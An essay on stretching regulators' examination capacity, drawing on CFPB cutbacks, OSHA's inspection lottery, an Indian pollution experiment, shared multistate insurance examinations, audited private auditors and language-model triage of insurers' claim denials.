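The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has lost much of its capacity since its examiners found fairer alternatives to credit card lenders' models. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the Bureau closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations after adopting new priorities. The Bureau's staff shrank by 679 people, or almost 40 percent, between January 2025 and July 2026. A plan to cut 67 percent of the workforce is still in litigation.

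The Bureau resumed examinations in spring 2026. It selected about 70 companies for the year, roughly half the usual number (Gillison, 2026, *US consumer watchdog examiners adopt lighter touch amid pressure and threats*). More than half of the spring examinations went through an "expedited review", which means examiners found only minor problems, if any, and didn't refer them to the Bureau's lawyers. Such reviews used to be rare, because the Bureau picks the companies it considers riskiest.

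The companies may have done nothing wrong, but Austin Hinkle, a former lawyer in the Bureau's supervision division, told Gillison that so many expedited reviews suggest either that the leadership chose the wrong companies or that it was telling staff to back off. Examiners must now recite a "humility pledge" promising to work collaboratively with the company, and a senior examiner warned staff of unpleasant consequences if they were too aggressive.

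These changes compound. If an agency examines half as many companies and is half as likely to pursue what it finds, a company's expected penalty falls by three quarters. The real fall may be larger, since GAO reports that the Bureau has started one enforcement case under its new priorities, whereas it used to start between 8 and 56 a year.

The Bureau says the changes reduce the burden on companies and respect the legal limits on its authority. It plans to leave more companies to state regulators that have ample powers and use them, but it hasn't said which companies or states it means. It has also stopped taking part in joint examinations with states, so a state that wants to check a lender's model may have to do so without the federal examiners who have done this work before.

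Some evidence suggests that a regulator can do well with fewer inspections. Blanc found that Britain inspected workplaces several times less often than Germany and had fewer fatal accidents. British inspectors focused more on guidance and on the greatest risks. He warns that he didn't choose the countries at random and that many other things could explain the difference. A regulator that reduces inspections and also discourages its examiners from looking hard is not following the British approach.

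### Choosing the inspections that do most good

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, has tested the effects of its inspections. OSHA and its state partners have the resources to visit fewer than 1 percent of about 8 million workplaces, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2024). One OSHA programme concentrates on workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. In many cases, a lottery decided which of these workplaces inspectors would visit in a given year.

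Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported research on the programme, describes a trial that used this lottery to compare 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Over the year of the inspection and the next three years, workplaces that OSHA drew had 3 percent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). OSHA inspected only about 80 percent of the workplaces it drew, so an inspection reduced these injuries by closer to 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per workplace. At $3,400 an inspection, OSHA spent about $4,250 for each serious injury it prevented.

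A later analysis of the same programme gives a larger benefit. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, or 9 percent. One reason for the difference is that OSHA also inspected 24 percent of the workplaces that lost the lottery within the next three years, which made the two groups more alike. A crude correction for this gives

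3% ÷ (0.80 − 0.24) ≈ 5.4%

so it can't explain the whole gap. The lower estimate is safer, because the researchers had committed to that analysis in advance. But even on the lower estimate the inspections seem good value, at least for OSHA.

Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to predict where inspections would have helped most. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting the workplaces where it expected an inspection to prevent the most. It could have prevented nearly as many by choosing those where it expected the most injuries. This helps a regulator of AI decision systems, because it is far easier to estimate how many people a system harms than how many an examination would save. A department could start by multiplying each insurer's denials by a rough guess at its error rate and the typical loss to a patient.

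A department that completes six examinations a year would have 60 after a decade, probably too few to train a useful model. OSHA had thousands of inspected workplaces to learn from. States would have to record their findings in the same format and pool them to have much chance of training one.

Extra inspections can achieve little when they are poorly targeted. In an experiment in India, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at some industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random, and compliance with pollution rules improved only slightly.

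The regulator already concentrated its own visits on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues found that it might inspect those plants ten times a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one inspection a year. The random visits therefore went mostly to plants that the regulator had less reason to worry about. An earlier version of the paper, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2014), reports that the regulator mainly imposed costs on extreme polluters, and that an average visit in the group with extra inspections cost plants about half as much as one in the ordinary group. In the researchers' simulations, visits that the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

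Both studies support using available information, rather than a lottery, to choose which sites to inspect when the aim is to reduce harm this year. But the threefold advantage in India and the doubling at OSHA come from models, and no agency in these studies tested the improved targeting in practice. Duflo and colleagues found that the Indian regulator had poor information about pollution, so it probably missed some dirty plants even when it chose its visits well.

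A regulator that gave up random selection altogether could no longer find this out. Johnson and colleagues could estimate the effect of an inspection only because OSHA had used a lottery. Without one, they would have had to compare workplaces that OSHA considered dangerous with workplaces it didn't, and the differences between the two groups would have hidden the effect.

Targeting also depends on records that firms help create. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, OSHA's data show that selecting firms by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many that comply fully. This method also misses dangerous firms whose rates are low because they report injuries inaccurately. An insurer that records denials as "closed, incomplete" could escape attention the same way.

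OSHA's programme suggests a compromise in which the department lists high-risk firms and chooses among them at random. Examiners would still go where they expect problems, and the department would learn what its examinations achieve. It would also need to make a few random visits to firms outside the list.

### Sharing examinations between states

An insurer that uses the same claims model in thirty states could in theory face thirty examinations of it. At 1,200 hours each, they would take 36,000 hours. A single examination shared by the states might take 2,400 hours for the replay, data checks and interviews, plus 100 hours per state to review local law and a sample of local files. The total would be 5,400 hours, or 85 percent fewer.

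In 2001 the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) wrote in *Market Conduct Regulation for a Competitive Environment* that the industry had "repeatedly implored" the National Association of Insurance Commissioners to streamline and coordinate market conduct examinations. It argued that small differences between states' laws and procedures add little protection but a lot of expense, which customers everywhere end up paying. NAMIC wanted an insurer's home state to coordinate these examinations, as the home state already does for solvency, and wanted regulators to put fixing problems ahead of penalties.

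The complaint is partly justified. NAIC reports that more than 99 percent of the solvency examinations states completed in 2020 were of insurers based in the examining state, because each state relies on the others. States also hold joint market conduct examinations, which the insurer's home state usually calls. Other states may take part, and each participant may accept the report. NAIC's handbook has a chapter on such collaboration, though a state can still decide to examine an insurer by itself.

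The usual reply, made by NAIC, is that treatment of customers varies from state to state. NAMIC itself accepts that state regulators are accessible and know what their residents need. Duplication also can't be very common on average if states complete about 500 market conduct examinations a year, although a low average doesn't help a large insurer that faces several of them.

A home state may also have reason to be lenient with a company that employs many of its voters. NAMIC's paper describes a similar problem in banking, where federal and state regulators compete to attract banks and may weaken consumer protection as a result. If the lead examiners miss a fault, thirty states will miss it.

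Software makes the insurers' argument stronger than it was in 2001. Thirty states could learn as much from one good replay of version 4.2 as from thirty. Each state still needs its own sample of decisions, because the policies, the laws and the employees who review recommendations may all differ. So it seems sensible to examine the model once and the decisions in each state, with one or two other states checking the lead examiners' work.

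States can also share work within a department. Financial examiners already visit insurers based in their state every few years, and they could collect the model inventory and check that the insurer keeps its logs. The pilot of NAIC's AI questionnaire brought examiners of both kinds together, according to NOLHGA (2026), an association of life and health insurance guaranty funds.

### Contractors and private auditors

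A department with no money to hire can use contractors and bill the insurer. In 2020 Delaware employed two market conduct examiners and Minnesota employed one, and each had another 13 on contract. Contractors are well suited to examining AI systems in one respect, because a department may need a statistician or a cardiologist for only a few weeks.

A contractor who charges by the hour earns more from a longer examination, and neither the contractor nor the department pays for the extra time. A contractor may also hope to work for the insurer later, which creates the opposite incentive. A fixed price for each stage would limit the incentive to prolong the examination. NAIC's handbook addresses conflicts of interest for every class of examiner, but a department still needs at least one employee who knows enough about AI to judge the contractor's work.

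Private audits could cover far more systems. If all 240 insurers in the hypothetical state had to hire an auditor every year, the department would have a report on each. But an auditor whom the insurer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and the New York State Comptroller's review of hiring software found potential problems with auditors' independence.

Spot checks can counter this. Suppose the department picks 20 of the 240 audits at random each year and spends 60 hours re-examining each one. That takes 1,200 hours, as much as one full examination. Each insurer has about an 8 percent chance of being checked, but an auditor who knowingly passes five faulty systems has about a 36 percent chance of having at least one re-examined. If the department can ban dishonest auditors from this work, those auditors risk losing much more than a single client's fee.

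Spot checks have to re-examine the decision files, because rereading the auditor's report would only show whether it was well written. Checks as superficial as New York City's reviews of hiring software would not deter anyone.

### Testing every record and reading files with AI

Automated tests can stretch examiners' time further than any of these arrangements. Once every insurer supplies its table of decisions in the same format, a department can write a test once and run it on every table. If checking one insurer's file and running the tests took 10 hours, the department could cover all 240 insurers in 2,400 hours, the time two full examinations take. It could check every insurer each year for late decisions, sudden jumps in denials, reviews that took twenty seconds and faxes with missing pages.

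The first year would take much longer, because insurers would misunderstand the request and send incomplete tables. Insurers would also have to pay to prepare the data, perhaps more in total than the department saves. Tests of this kind can't show whether a treatment was necessary.

Language models can help with that, because they can read the files themselves. Suppose 5,000 of an insurer's 50,000 denials are wrong, and the department's model flags 80 percent of the wrong denials and 10 percent of the correct ones. It flags 8,500 denials, of which 4,000, or 47 percent, are wrong. Of the 41,500 it doesn't flag, 1,000, or about 2.4 percent, are wrong.

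Examiners couldn't check all 8,500 files flagged by the AI reader, which would take 4,250 hours. They could instead read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged files, chosen at random, and weight the results by the total number of files in each group. That would estimate the error rate to within about 3 percentage points. Without the flags, the same precision would require 382 random files. Using the AI reader would therefore cut the examiners' reading time from 191 hours to 100, and they would still judge every file used in the estimate.

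Examiners should not skip the unflagged files. A fifth of the wrong denials are among them, and these may have something in common. An AI reader that sees only the first page of a medical record will probably report missing documentation, as the insurer's model did. If the insurer and the department use models from the same developer, both models may misread the same handwriting or billing code. A language model might also be more likely than a nurse to accept review notes that an insurer faked with another language model.

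The department would have to measure how well its reader works before relying on it, and again whenever the developer changes the underlying model. It can test the reader on files that blind reviewers have already decided. As in any blind re-decision, it should also withhold the reader's verdict from the examiners until they have reached their own.
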